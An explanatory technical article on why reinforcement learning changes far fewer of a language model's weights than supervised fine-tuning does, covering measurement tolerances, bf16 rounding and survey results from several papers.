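# Sparsity and low rank of reinforcement-learning weight updates in language models

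## Weight updates, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

A large language model computes its answers using billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In the long first stage, the model learns to predict text. Shorter stages then teach it to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, has become a standard late stage. It takes a lot of computing and can considerably change what a model is able to do. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, includes an example from the Qwen3 family of open models, in which 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6%.

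In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed by more than 0.00001, whereas training on example answers had changed nearly all of them. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this a paradox, since a costly process with large gains seems to change very little of the model.

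Outsiders often have a model's weights but no account of its training. If reinforcement learning leaves a recognisable pattern in the weights, they could use it to infer how the developer trained the model. The inference fails if the pattern comes from something else that tends to accompany reinforcement learning, such as small training steps or low-precision number formats.

### Stages and checkpoints

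In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it, over trillions of tokens. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released a checkpoint, a saved copy of all the weights, for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then added two shorter runs, one on selected data and one on long documents. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict the tokens of a fixed set of example answers, followed by preference tuning and finally reinforcement learning.

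A weight update is the difference between two checkpoints, entry by entry:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

At each step, the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, makes a change much smaller than the full weight update. The 7-billion-weight Think model took 1,400 reinforcement-learning steps, and the weight update for that stage is the sum of the changes, so a weight that rises and then returns to its starting value counts as unchanged. A sparse update, one in which most entries are zero, does not make the model sparse. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the starting weights are mostly non-zero and stay that way.

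Which checkpoint to subtract from the final model depends on the order of the training stages. In the conventional order of pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning, it is the SFT checkpoint. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, and the RL-Zero variants of Olmo 3, it is the base model. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 needs care because, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its SFT stage starts from the SFT checkpoint of Think, not from the base model. Developers also reorder the stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the sequence for Apertus 1.5, an open model from Switzerland, as SFT, reinforcement learning, preference tuning and a final alignment stage.

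Subtracting the base model from a finished one gives the sum of everything in between. For Olmo 3 Think that is

$$\Delta W_{\text{total}} = \Delta W_{\text{SFT}} + \Delta W_{\text{preference}} + \Delta W_{\text{RL}}$$

If SFT changed nearly every weight, the total difference between the first and last checkpoints will look dense, even if the later stages changed few weights. Someone who has only those two checkpoints then can't tell whether the later updates were sparse.

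### The two losses

A loss is a number that training pushes down by adjusting the weights. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. SFT draws prompts and stored answers $y^*$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

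Reinforcement learning for language models mostly relies on a policy-gradient loss ("policy" is the field's word for the model being trained):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \Big[ A(x,y) \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $t$ runs over the tokens of an answer, and the advantage $A(x,y)$ measures how much better the answer scored than expected. Once the model has written an answer, the gradient calculation treats that answer as fixed. The policy-gradient loss becomes the SFT loss if $A$ is always 1 and a stored answer $y^*$ replaces the model's own answer $y$.

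The first difference between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning is the source of the training text. SFT is off-policy because its answers come from people or other models. The policy-gradient loss is on-policy because it uses text sampled from the current model. Real systems only approximate on-policy training, since they often generate answers on separate machines whose copy of the weights is out of date. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) defines the off-policy delay as the number of optimiser steps between the weights that generated an answer and the weights being updated on it. Ettinger and colleagues capped this delay at 1 step for the 7B Think model and at 8 steps in their other reinforcement-learning runs.

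SFT also provides a denser training signal, because every token of the answer is a target. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with a known solution or running unit tests on a program, typically returns one score for the whole answer, and that score is applied to every token. Thinking Machines describe this as a fixed number of bits per attempt, whatever its length. A pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit, even for an answer of 30,000 tokens. If a model answers "21" to a sum and fails the check, the score doesn't show whether it mixed up the order of operations or made an arithmetic slip. However, the advantage can be negative, so reinforcement learning can lower an answer's probability directly, whereas the SFT loss only moves the model towards the stored text.

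The two methods also differ in the learning rate, the multiplier that sets the size of each optimiser step. Neither formula includes it, but by convention it is usually far smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute this to stability. In their experiments, training broke down at learning rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

### KL divergence, PPO, GRPO and DPO

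Many recipes hold the model near its starting behaviour. To do so they need a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions agree. Suppose a model can choose between two tokens, and training moves it from even odds to 90% against 10%. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. Swapping the roles gives about 0.51, so the order matters. The KL-regularised objective that Zhu and colleagues give for RLVR subtracts this quantity from the reward,

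$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \big[ R(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)) \big]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some recent recipes set $\beta$ to zero. Note that KL divergence compares output probabilities and not weights, so a small value does not by itself imply that few weights moved.

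Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) restrains each update in another way: once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one has moved too far from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing. Ettinger and colleagues used a band from 0.8 to 1.272. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops PPO's separate network for predicting rewards, and instead compares several answers to the same prompt:

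$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt and two are correct. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

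Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from fixed pairs of answers, one preferred ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$), and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues used a version that divides by answer length, and maximised

$$\mathbb{E} \left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

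where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reference model appears in the formula, so DPO carries an implicit KL penalty. The model being trained, however, writes nothing during training.

Whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning therefore depends on the definition, and a published average over "RL models" can cover quite different kinds of training. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning but mark it as off-policy and offline. Of the ten reinforcement-learning checkpoints in their main comparison, six were trained with DPO or other methods they mark the same way, and four were trained on fresh samples from the model itself. Zhu and colleagues restrict their reinforcement-learning comparisons to RLVR, and Ettinger and colleagues treat DPO as a separate stage called preference tuning.

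### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher. In off-policy distillation, the teacher generates answers and the student trains on them with the ordinary SFT loss. Much of what researchers call SFT is distillation of this kind. For example, the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think includes about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The known weakness of this method is that the student trains only on text the teacher generated. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it soon has to continue from text unlike its training data.

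On-policy distillation (OPD) lets the student write the answer and has the teacher grade every token. The version that Thinking Machines use penalises each token by

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which averages out to the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. A token that the student finds likely and the teacher finds unlikely gets a large penalty. OPD is useful for the puzzle about weights because it separates two things that RLVR always combines, the model's own text and a sparse reward. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, built their study on this point: if sparse rewards cause sparse updates, a teacher's dense feedback should make the updates denser.

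Ettinger and colleagues chose the learning rates below for their 7B models, except for the OPD rate, which comes from the main runs of Yu and colleagues.

| Method | Who writes the text | Signal | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | people or other models | every token | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| DPO | usually other models, in advance | one preference per pair | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ to $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
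| RLVR | the model itself | one score per answer | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| OPD | the student itself | every token | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

At this size, the SFT learning rate is 50 to 80 times the reinforcement-learning rate. Yu and colleagues used a smaller but still tenfold gap, with $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for OPD. An SFT checkpoint and a reinforcement-learning checkpoint therefore differ in training text, training signal and learning rate, so comparing them directly does not show which of these matters.

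### Adam and LoRA

The learning rate carries more weight here than it would with simple gradient descent, because nearly all language-model training uses the optimiser Adam or a close relative. Simple gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient, so large gradients make large steps. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, $\hat m$ of its gradient and $\hat v$ of its squared gradient, and moves the weight by

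$$\Delta w = -\eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, the fraction is close to 1 in size whether the gradient is large or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $\hat m$ averages towards zero while $\hat v$ does not, and the weight barely moves. Miahi and Belilovsky conclude that a typical step is about one learning rate long. At $\eta = 10^{-6}$ a weight moves by roughly a millionth per step, and 1,400 steps in the same direction would carry it about 0.0014.

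Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, whose product $BA$ it adds to $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 LoRA trains 131,072 numbers. Merging the product into $W$ usually changes almost every entry, but the update can never have a rank above 16. A low-rank update from LoRA is therefore a consequence of the method. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints of Mukherjee and colleagues come from full fine-tuning, which lets the optimiser change every weight and doesn't limit the update's rank.

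### How bf16 spaces its numbers

Developers release most open models in bf16, a format with 16 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1. Seven bits allow $2^7 = 128$ evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next, so neighbouring values between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$ are $2^{k-7}$ apart. This gap doubles at each power of two. It is about 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16.

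Whether a change to a weight shows up in a bf16 checkpoint depends on the size of the weight as well as the size of the change, because bf16 values are spaced further apart at larger magnitudes. Weights in language models are often around 0.01 in size. Between $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-6}$, the range that contains 0.01, adjacent bf16 values are $2^{-14}$, or about 0.000061, apart. Three consecutive values are 0.009949, 0.010010 and 0.010071, so adding 0.00001 to 0.010010 gives a result that rounds back to 0.010010. For a weight near 0.001, the gap is only about 0.0000076, and the same addition moves the stored value to its neighbour.

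Checkpoint formats vary, and a 32-bit file can record changes that a bf16 file cannot. Yu and colleagues therefore convert both checkpoints to bf16, then expand both to 32 bits before subtracting, so that the subtraction adds no further rounding. The result is the net change between the two bf16 versions.

### Singular value decomposition

Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, and counting changed entries says nothing about how the changes fit together. Singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies the missing description. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each the product of a column vector, a row vector and a non-negative strength called a singular value, in order from strongest to weakest. For a small example,

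$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 3 and 1. Their squares, 9 and 1, add up to 10, as do the squares of the four entries. So the stronger piece accounts for 90% of the total, which researchers call its share of the energy. Its vectors give the matrix's principal direction.

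If training adds 0.1 to every entry, the update is fully dense but has rank one. It lies exactly along the principal direction and raises the larger singular value from 3 to 3.2. If training adds 0.1 to only the two diagonal entries, the update is sparse, because half the matrix is unchanged, but it has full rank, with two equal singular values. Adding 0.1 to the diagonal entries and subtracting 0.1 from the others again changes every entry, but it leaves the larger singular value at 3 and raises the smaller one from 1 to 1.2. Sparsity, low rank and avoidance of the principal directions are separate properties, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

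## How many weights change

Update sparsity is the share of a model's weights that a training stage leaves unchanged. For a model with $n$ weights, Mukherjee and colleagues define it as

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

where $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ list all the weights before and after the stage, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries. If 1.4 billion of a model's 7 billion weights change, the update sparsity is 80%.

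The formula needs a rule for when a difference counts as zero. The usual rule sets a tolerance $\epsilon$ and treats a weight as unchanged when

$$|\theta^1_i - \theta^0_i| \le \epsilon$$

Mukherjee and colleagues chose $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ to allow for limited numerical precision, and they note that the machine-learning library PyTorch has the same default for checking gradients. That default has no particular connection to the size of a language model's weights. For some models, the choice of $\epsilon$ changes the result by almost 30 percentage points.

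### Public checkpoints before and after training

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten pairs of public checkpoints, each pair taken before and after a stage of reinforcement learning or preference tuning. KTO, ORPO and SimPO are methods related to DPO that also learn from fixed answers. PRIME is an on-policy method in which a second model scores the intermediate steps of an answer.

| Model after the stage | Method | Training text | Weights unchanged ($\epsilon = 10^{-5}$) |
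|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B KTO | KTO | fixed answers | 96.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B DPO | DPO | fixed answers | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 8B SimPO | SimPO | fixed answers | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | own samples | 86.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | DPO | fixed answers | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B KTO | KTO | fixed answers | 81.2% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | own samples | 80.8% |
| Eurus-2 7B PRIME | PRIME | own samples | 77.0% |
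| Mistral ORPO beta | ORPO | fixed answers | 76.9% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | GRPO | own samples | 68.5% |

The three highest figures come from preference training on fixed answers. Among the four models trained on their own samples, sparsity ranged from 68.5% to 86.0%.

For comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues measured three SFT stages and found that only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same. These were the SFT stages of the two Tulu models and Eurus-2, and each came immediately before a stage in the table. In all three cases the same model went through a dense update followed by a sparse one, so the model family can't explain the difference. The difference could still come from the training text, the training signal, the learning rate or the number of steps.

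Mukherjee and colleagues found a wider range of sparsity than the ten checkpoints show. Their appendix reports a sparsity of 53.2% at the same tolerance for a sister model, Mistral ORPO alpha. It also gives 76.4% for the SimPO model that the main comparison lists at 86.5%, and assigns the 86.5% to a different Llama 3 model, so one of the two tables probably has the wrong name. Even with these differences, the preference-trained and reinforcement-learning models remain far from the SFT figures.

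### Where in the model the changes fall

Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly every layer and every type of weight matrix of a DPO model and a PRIME model, so the changes were not confined to a few layers. Only the layer normalisation weights, a small set that rescales the signals inside each layer, hardly changed at all. Yu and colleagues also found changes in all the major matrices after on-policy distillation (OPD), and no single type consistently changed more than the others.

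Normalisation weights may stay fixed because they tend to be much larger than the entries of the big matrices, so their bf16 values lie further apart and a small change is more likely to be rounded away. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that these weights almost never changed in SFT models either. In their 7B models, the two training methods differed more clearly in the output head, the final matrix that turns internal signals into a score for each token. SFT changed it considerably, while reinforcement learning rarely did.

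Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, followed a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model of this type through ten successive weight updates. Although each token used only a few experts, about 98% of the expert tensors (the arrays that hold the experts' weights) had at least one changed weight in all ten updates, and only 14 tensors never changed. The unchanged weights were therefore mixed with changed ones throughout the model, rather than confined to whole layers or experts that training skipped.

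### Retraining only the changed weights

If most weights end up where they started, perhaps training never needed them. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this idea with a second training run:

1. Train the starting model in the ordinary way, and call the result $\theta_{\text{full}}$.
2. Compare it with the starting model and build a mask $m$, which has a 1 for every weight that changed and a 0 for every weight that did not.
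3. Return to the starting model and repeat the training with the same data, settings and number of steps.
4. At every step, multiply the gradient by the mask, $m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, before adjusting the weights. This freezes every weight that has a 0 in the mask.
5. Compare the new model, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$, with $\theta_{\text{full}}$.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained the subnetwork alone once with DPO, on an 8B Tulu model, and once with PRIME, on a 7B Qwen2.5-Math model. With a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, 94.0% of the final weights matched those from full training for DPO, and 90.5% did for PRIME. Accuracy was equal to or better than that of full training on every test. For DPO, the average over five tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% for full training. For PRIME, the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%, with the largest gains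 on the hardest problems. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that training the subnetwork alone gives nearly the same model as training all the weights.

The match between the weights is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the frozen weights match by construction. Both the full run and the mask left them at their starting values. If the two full runs were about as sparse as the public DPO and PRIME checkpoints (81.4% and 77.0%), frozen weights account for 81.4 of the 94.0 percentage points of matching weights for DPO. Of the weights that were free to change, only about two thirds matched for DPO and about three fifths for PRIME.

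Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the models match completely at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but this tolerance is very loose for reinforcement learning. At the same tolerance, Yu and colleagues count 99.99% of one vision-language model's weights as unchanged by reinforcement learning, so the versions before and after training would also match almost completely.

The accuracy results are more informative, but they need a control: a mask of the same size that selects weights at random. Yu and colleagues included one when they repeated the experiment with OPD. They scored a 1.5B model on two years of the AIME competition and took each run's best average:

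| Weights free to change | Best average score |
|---|---|
| all | 35.5% |
| those that changed in the full run | 35.1% |
| a random set of the same size | 32.9% |

The starting model averaged about 26.8%, so the learned mask recovered roughly 95% of the gain and the random mask roughly 70%. A second experiment, on geometry problems with images, gave the same order, with scores of 55.7%, 54.2% and 52.3%. Yu and colleagues tried only one random mask per experiment, so the exact gap between the two masks is uncertain. Still, the results support a more modest version of the conjecture, that the weights that changed are enough to reproduce most of the improvement and are a better choice than random ones, though a model can also learn much of the task by changing a different set.

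### What a fixed tolerance misses

The spacing between bf16 values grows with the size of the weight, so a single tolerance does not suit every weight. Near 0.01, the spacing is about six times the tolerance of $10^{-5}$, so any change to the stored value counts. Near 0.001, the spacing is only about $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$, so a weight can move to the next bf16 value and still count as unchanged. In a more extreme example from Zhu and colleagues, a weight doubles from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. It moves through more than 100 bf16 values but still counts as unchanged, because the difference is a tenth of the tolerance.

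The tolerance can hide real changes in weights smaller than about 0.002 in size, which are a minority. In five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the median weight was between about 0.010 and 0.018 in size, and the smallest 5% were below a cut-off that ranged from 0.0008 to 0.0016 across models. More than 5% of weights were therefore small enough to be affected. Tiny updates are also most likely to change the bf16 values of these small weights, so the error is larger than their number suggests.

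When both checkpoints are in bf16, a fixed tolerance can make an update look sparser than it is, but never denser. Identical values always count as unchanged, but different values also do if their difference is within the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues show the size of this effect in their appendix, where they repeat the count with tolerances down to $10^{-8}$. A tolerance of $10^{-8}$ is close to a test of exact equality, since it can miss changes only in weights smaller than about two millionths.

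| Model | Unchanged at $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged at $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct SimPO | 89.1% | 59.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B RL | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The stricter test changes the models' order as well as their measured sparsity. Eurus KTO moves from the sparsest model in the survey to around the middle, and Math-Shepherd falls from well above DeepSeekMath to well below it. The four largest drops, of 24 to 30 points, are all in models built on Mistral 7B, which would make sense if that model has unusually small weights. The claim that reinforcement learning leaves at least two thirds of the weights unchanged is false under the stricter test, but even the lowest figure in the appendix, 50.4% for Mistral ORPO alpha, is far above the 6%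 to 15% for SFT.

A looser tolerance raises the share of weights counted as unchanged, mainly for reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues found that 77.4% of the weights of DeepScaleR, a 1.5B maths model, were unchanged under exact equality in bf16, 77.9% at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ and 94.2% at $10^{-4}$. For an SFT run from the same starting model, the shares were 26.6%, 26.6% and 31.6%. Most of the SFT changes are larger than any of these tolerances, so loosening the tolerance adds few unchanged weights.

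### A test that follows the bf16 spacing

Zhu and colleagues replace the fixed tolerance with a relative one. A weight $w$ counts as unchanged from its new value $\hat w$ when

$$|\hat w - w| \le \eta \max(|w|, |\hat w|), \qquad \eta = 10^{-3}$$

Two different bf16 numbers always differ by at least 1/256, or about 0.39%, of the larger one. A threshold of 0.1% is smaller than that, so for two bf16 checkpoints the test amounts to checking whether the stored bits are the same.

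The test covered twelve RLVR checkpoints and three SFT checkpoints. Between 36.3% and 91.7% of the weights stayed the same in RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in SFT. In Klear-Reasoner 8B, 0.6% of the weights stayed the same in SFT and 69.5% in the GRPO stage that followed. UniReason 14B has an SFT version and a reinforcement-learning version, both trained from the same base model. The SFT version left 18.8% of the base model's weights unchanged, and the reinforcement-learning version left 68.3% unchanged.

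Some of the lower figures probably reflect the file format rather than the stricter test. For DeepScaleR, Zhu and colleagues report 53.8%, whereas Yu and colleagues found 77.4% of the weights exactly equal after converting both checkpoints to bf16. The two figures should agree if both tests checked for matching bf16 bits. Yu and colleagues mention that DeepScaleR's developers released it as a 32-bit file, which may explain the gap. In a 32-bit file, a weight can move from 0.010010 to 0.010025. This 0.15% change exceeds the relative test's 0.1% threshold, but in bf16 the new value rounds back to 0.010010. Applying the relative test directly to the 32-bit file would therefore count changes that conversion to bf16 removes. The same may be true of DeepCoder, another 1.5B model, for which Zhu and colleagues report 45.5% and Wu and colleagues report 70.3%.

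Sparsity figures can therefore be compared only if each is reported with its tolerance and the number format the weights were in when they were subtracted. For an unfamiliar checkpoint, the simplest method is to convert the weights from before and after training to bf16 and test for exact equality, because this requires no tolerance.

### Overlap between the two methods

In the main comparisons by Mukherjee and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, every reinforcement-learning or preference-trained checkpoint had a sparser update than every SFT checkpoint. But in separate tests with a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% of the weights unchanged, while SFT on a model's own filtered answers left about 90% unchanged. Wu and colleagues found further exceptions among public checkpoints. They state a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, but their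 77.36% for DeepScaleR is identical to the share of exactly equal weights reported by Yu and colleagues. For that model, the two criteria give results only about half a percentage point apart.

| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | lul-SFT | SFT | 12.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | MiniMath | SFT | 60.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | DeepCoder | GRPO | 70.3% |
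| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | RLinf-math | GRPO | 70.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | E1-Math | GRPO | 75.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | DeepScaleR | GRPO | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Aryabhata 1.0 | SFT | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Satori-SFT | SFT | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPG | policy gradient | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Oat-Zero | GRPO variant | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH-RL | GRPO | 85.7% |

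SFT left 60.4% of MiniMath's weights unchanged, more than the 46.5% that reinforcement learning left unchanged in GPG. Two other SFT models had 12% and 22% unchanged, so values well above zero are not rare. A small learning rate could produce a result like MiniMath's. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) found that sparsity in its distillation runs depended on the learning rate, not on the source of the training text.

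Yu and colleagues found a reinforcement-learning run that changed nearly as many weights as SFT. GRPO training left only 34.7% of the weights in JustRL, a 1.5B model, unchanged at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, while two SFT runs from the same starting model left 26.6% and 29.0% unchanged. The gap between JustRL and the closer SFT run is less than six points, too small to distinguish the methods by sparsity alone. The typical difference between reinforcement learning and SFT is still large, and most checkpoints fall clearly on one side. However, a sparsity between about 35% and 60% is compatible with either method, even before accounting for differences in measurement. The exceptions that Mukherjee and colleagues found lie well outside that range, so a very high or very low value is not conclusive either.

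### Training length

Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints from one PRIME run with the starting model. Sparsity fell as training went on, but more and more slowly, and appeared to level off near 80% at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. They also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which 86.0% of weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps, over 20 times as many as PRIME. They conclude that training length affects sparsity mostly at the beginning.

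The comparison with R1-Zero only weakly supports a plateau, because R1-Zero is a much larger model from another family and was trained with a different recipe. Larger size may itself make updates sparser. In the survey's one direct comparison, DPO left 95.2% of the weights unchanged in the 70B Tulu model and 81.4% in the 8B model. R1-Zero's update could therefore have become much less sparse over its long training run and still be sparser than PRIME's.

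ProRL, a long reinforcement-learning run by Nvidia, is more direct evidence that sparsity can keep falling. It started from the same 1.5B model as DeepScaleR and trained for more than 3,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Zhu and colleagues measured a sparsity of 38.4% for the first release and 36.3% for the second. On the same test, three other reinforcement-learning models trained from that 1.5B model had sparsities of 45.5% to 53.8%. Training length may not explain the whole gap, because the ProRL models also had more varied training data, and a difference in file format could contribute.

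The share of changed weights also grew within single runs. Zhu and colleagues found this in a run of their own, which they examined after 240, 720 and 1,200 steps. Wu and colleagues saw sparsity decline gradually during PPO training of a 1B and a 4B model, while accuracy fluctuated.

Mukherjee and colleagues consider whether all their models trained too briefly and whether sparsity would shrink with much more training. They doubt this matters in practice, because developers avoid overtraining. But ProRL was a practical run meant to improve the model, and it changed almost two thirds of the weights. The plateau near 80% looks specific to one run and its settings rather than a general limit.

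### Single steps and whole runs

Several papers from 2026 report sparsities of about 99% for a single weight update, not a whole training stage, on models with up to 671 billion weights. Engineers measured single updates because they wanted to send less data between the machines that train a model and the machines that generate its answers.

Hu and colleagues compared the bf16 weights immediately before and after each transfer and found that at least 98% stayed the same in four models, of 8B, 30B, 106B and 671B weights. They tried five kinds of reinforcement learning on the 30B model, including one for agents that use tools, and in each an average of 99.3% to 99.4% of the weights stayed the same. More than 99% of the weights changed in the trainer's own 32-bit copy, so rounding to bf16 hides almost all of the changes in a single update. Miahi and Belilovsky found about 99% sparsity per step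 across 400 steps in models from 0.5B to 7B. In *AuroraRL* (2026), a system for training across distant machines, the share of changed bf16 weights quickly fell below 1% and stayed there for 800 steps.

A per-step sparsity of 99% does not by itself determine how many weights a run will change. If each step changed a random 1% of the weights, 98% of them would have changed at least once after 400 steps. But the same weights tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth transfer in the 30B model, roughly three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier transfer. In the PRIME run, about 7% of the weights changed between one checkpoint and the next. Random selection would have changed about 77% of the weights over the 20 intervals, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that only about 28% ever changed. Of all the weights, 20% ended up different from the start, and another 8%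 changed but returned to their starting values.

The largest models with figures for a whole training stage are still those in the 2025 surveys. Update sparsity was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 95.2% for the 70B Tulu model, both at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, and 91.7% on the relative test for UloRL, a 30B mixture-of-experts model. All three had sparser updates than most of the small models, but no source has varied size while keeping the recipe fixed. The table below lists the main measurements and their tolerances.

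| Source | What the figure covers | Tolerance | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 10 reinforcement-learning and preference stages | $10^{-5}$ | 68.5% to 96.0% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 12 such stages in the appendix | $10^{-8}$ | 50.4% to 87.6% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 3 SFT stages | $10^{-5}$ | 6% to 15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 12 RLVR stages | 0.1% of the weight | 36.3% to 91.7% |
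| Zhu and colleagues | 3 SFT stages | 0.1% of the weight | 0.6% to 18.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 7 reinforcement-learning stages | $10^{-5}$ | 46.5% to 85.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | 6 SFT stages | $10^{-5}$ | 2.3% to 60.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | 3 RLVR stages | exact equality in bf16 | 34.4% to 84.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 7 OPD stages | exact equality in bf16 | 62.2% to 82.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | 3 SFT and offline distillation stages | exact equality in bf16 | 3.1% to 28.9% |
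| Miahi and Belilovsky | single steps, 0.5B to 7B | exact equality in bf16 | about 99% |
| Hu and colleagues | single transfers, 8B to 671B | exact equality in bf16 | at least 98% |
| *AuroraRL* | single steps over an 800-step run | exact equality in bf16 | above 99% after the early steps |

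## How rounding and small learning rates hide changes

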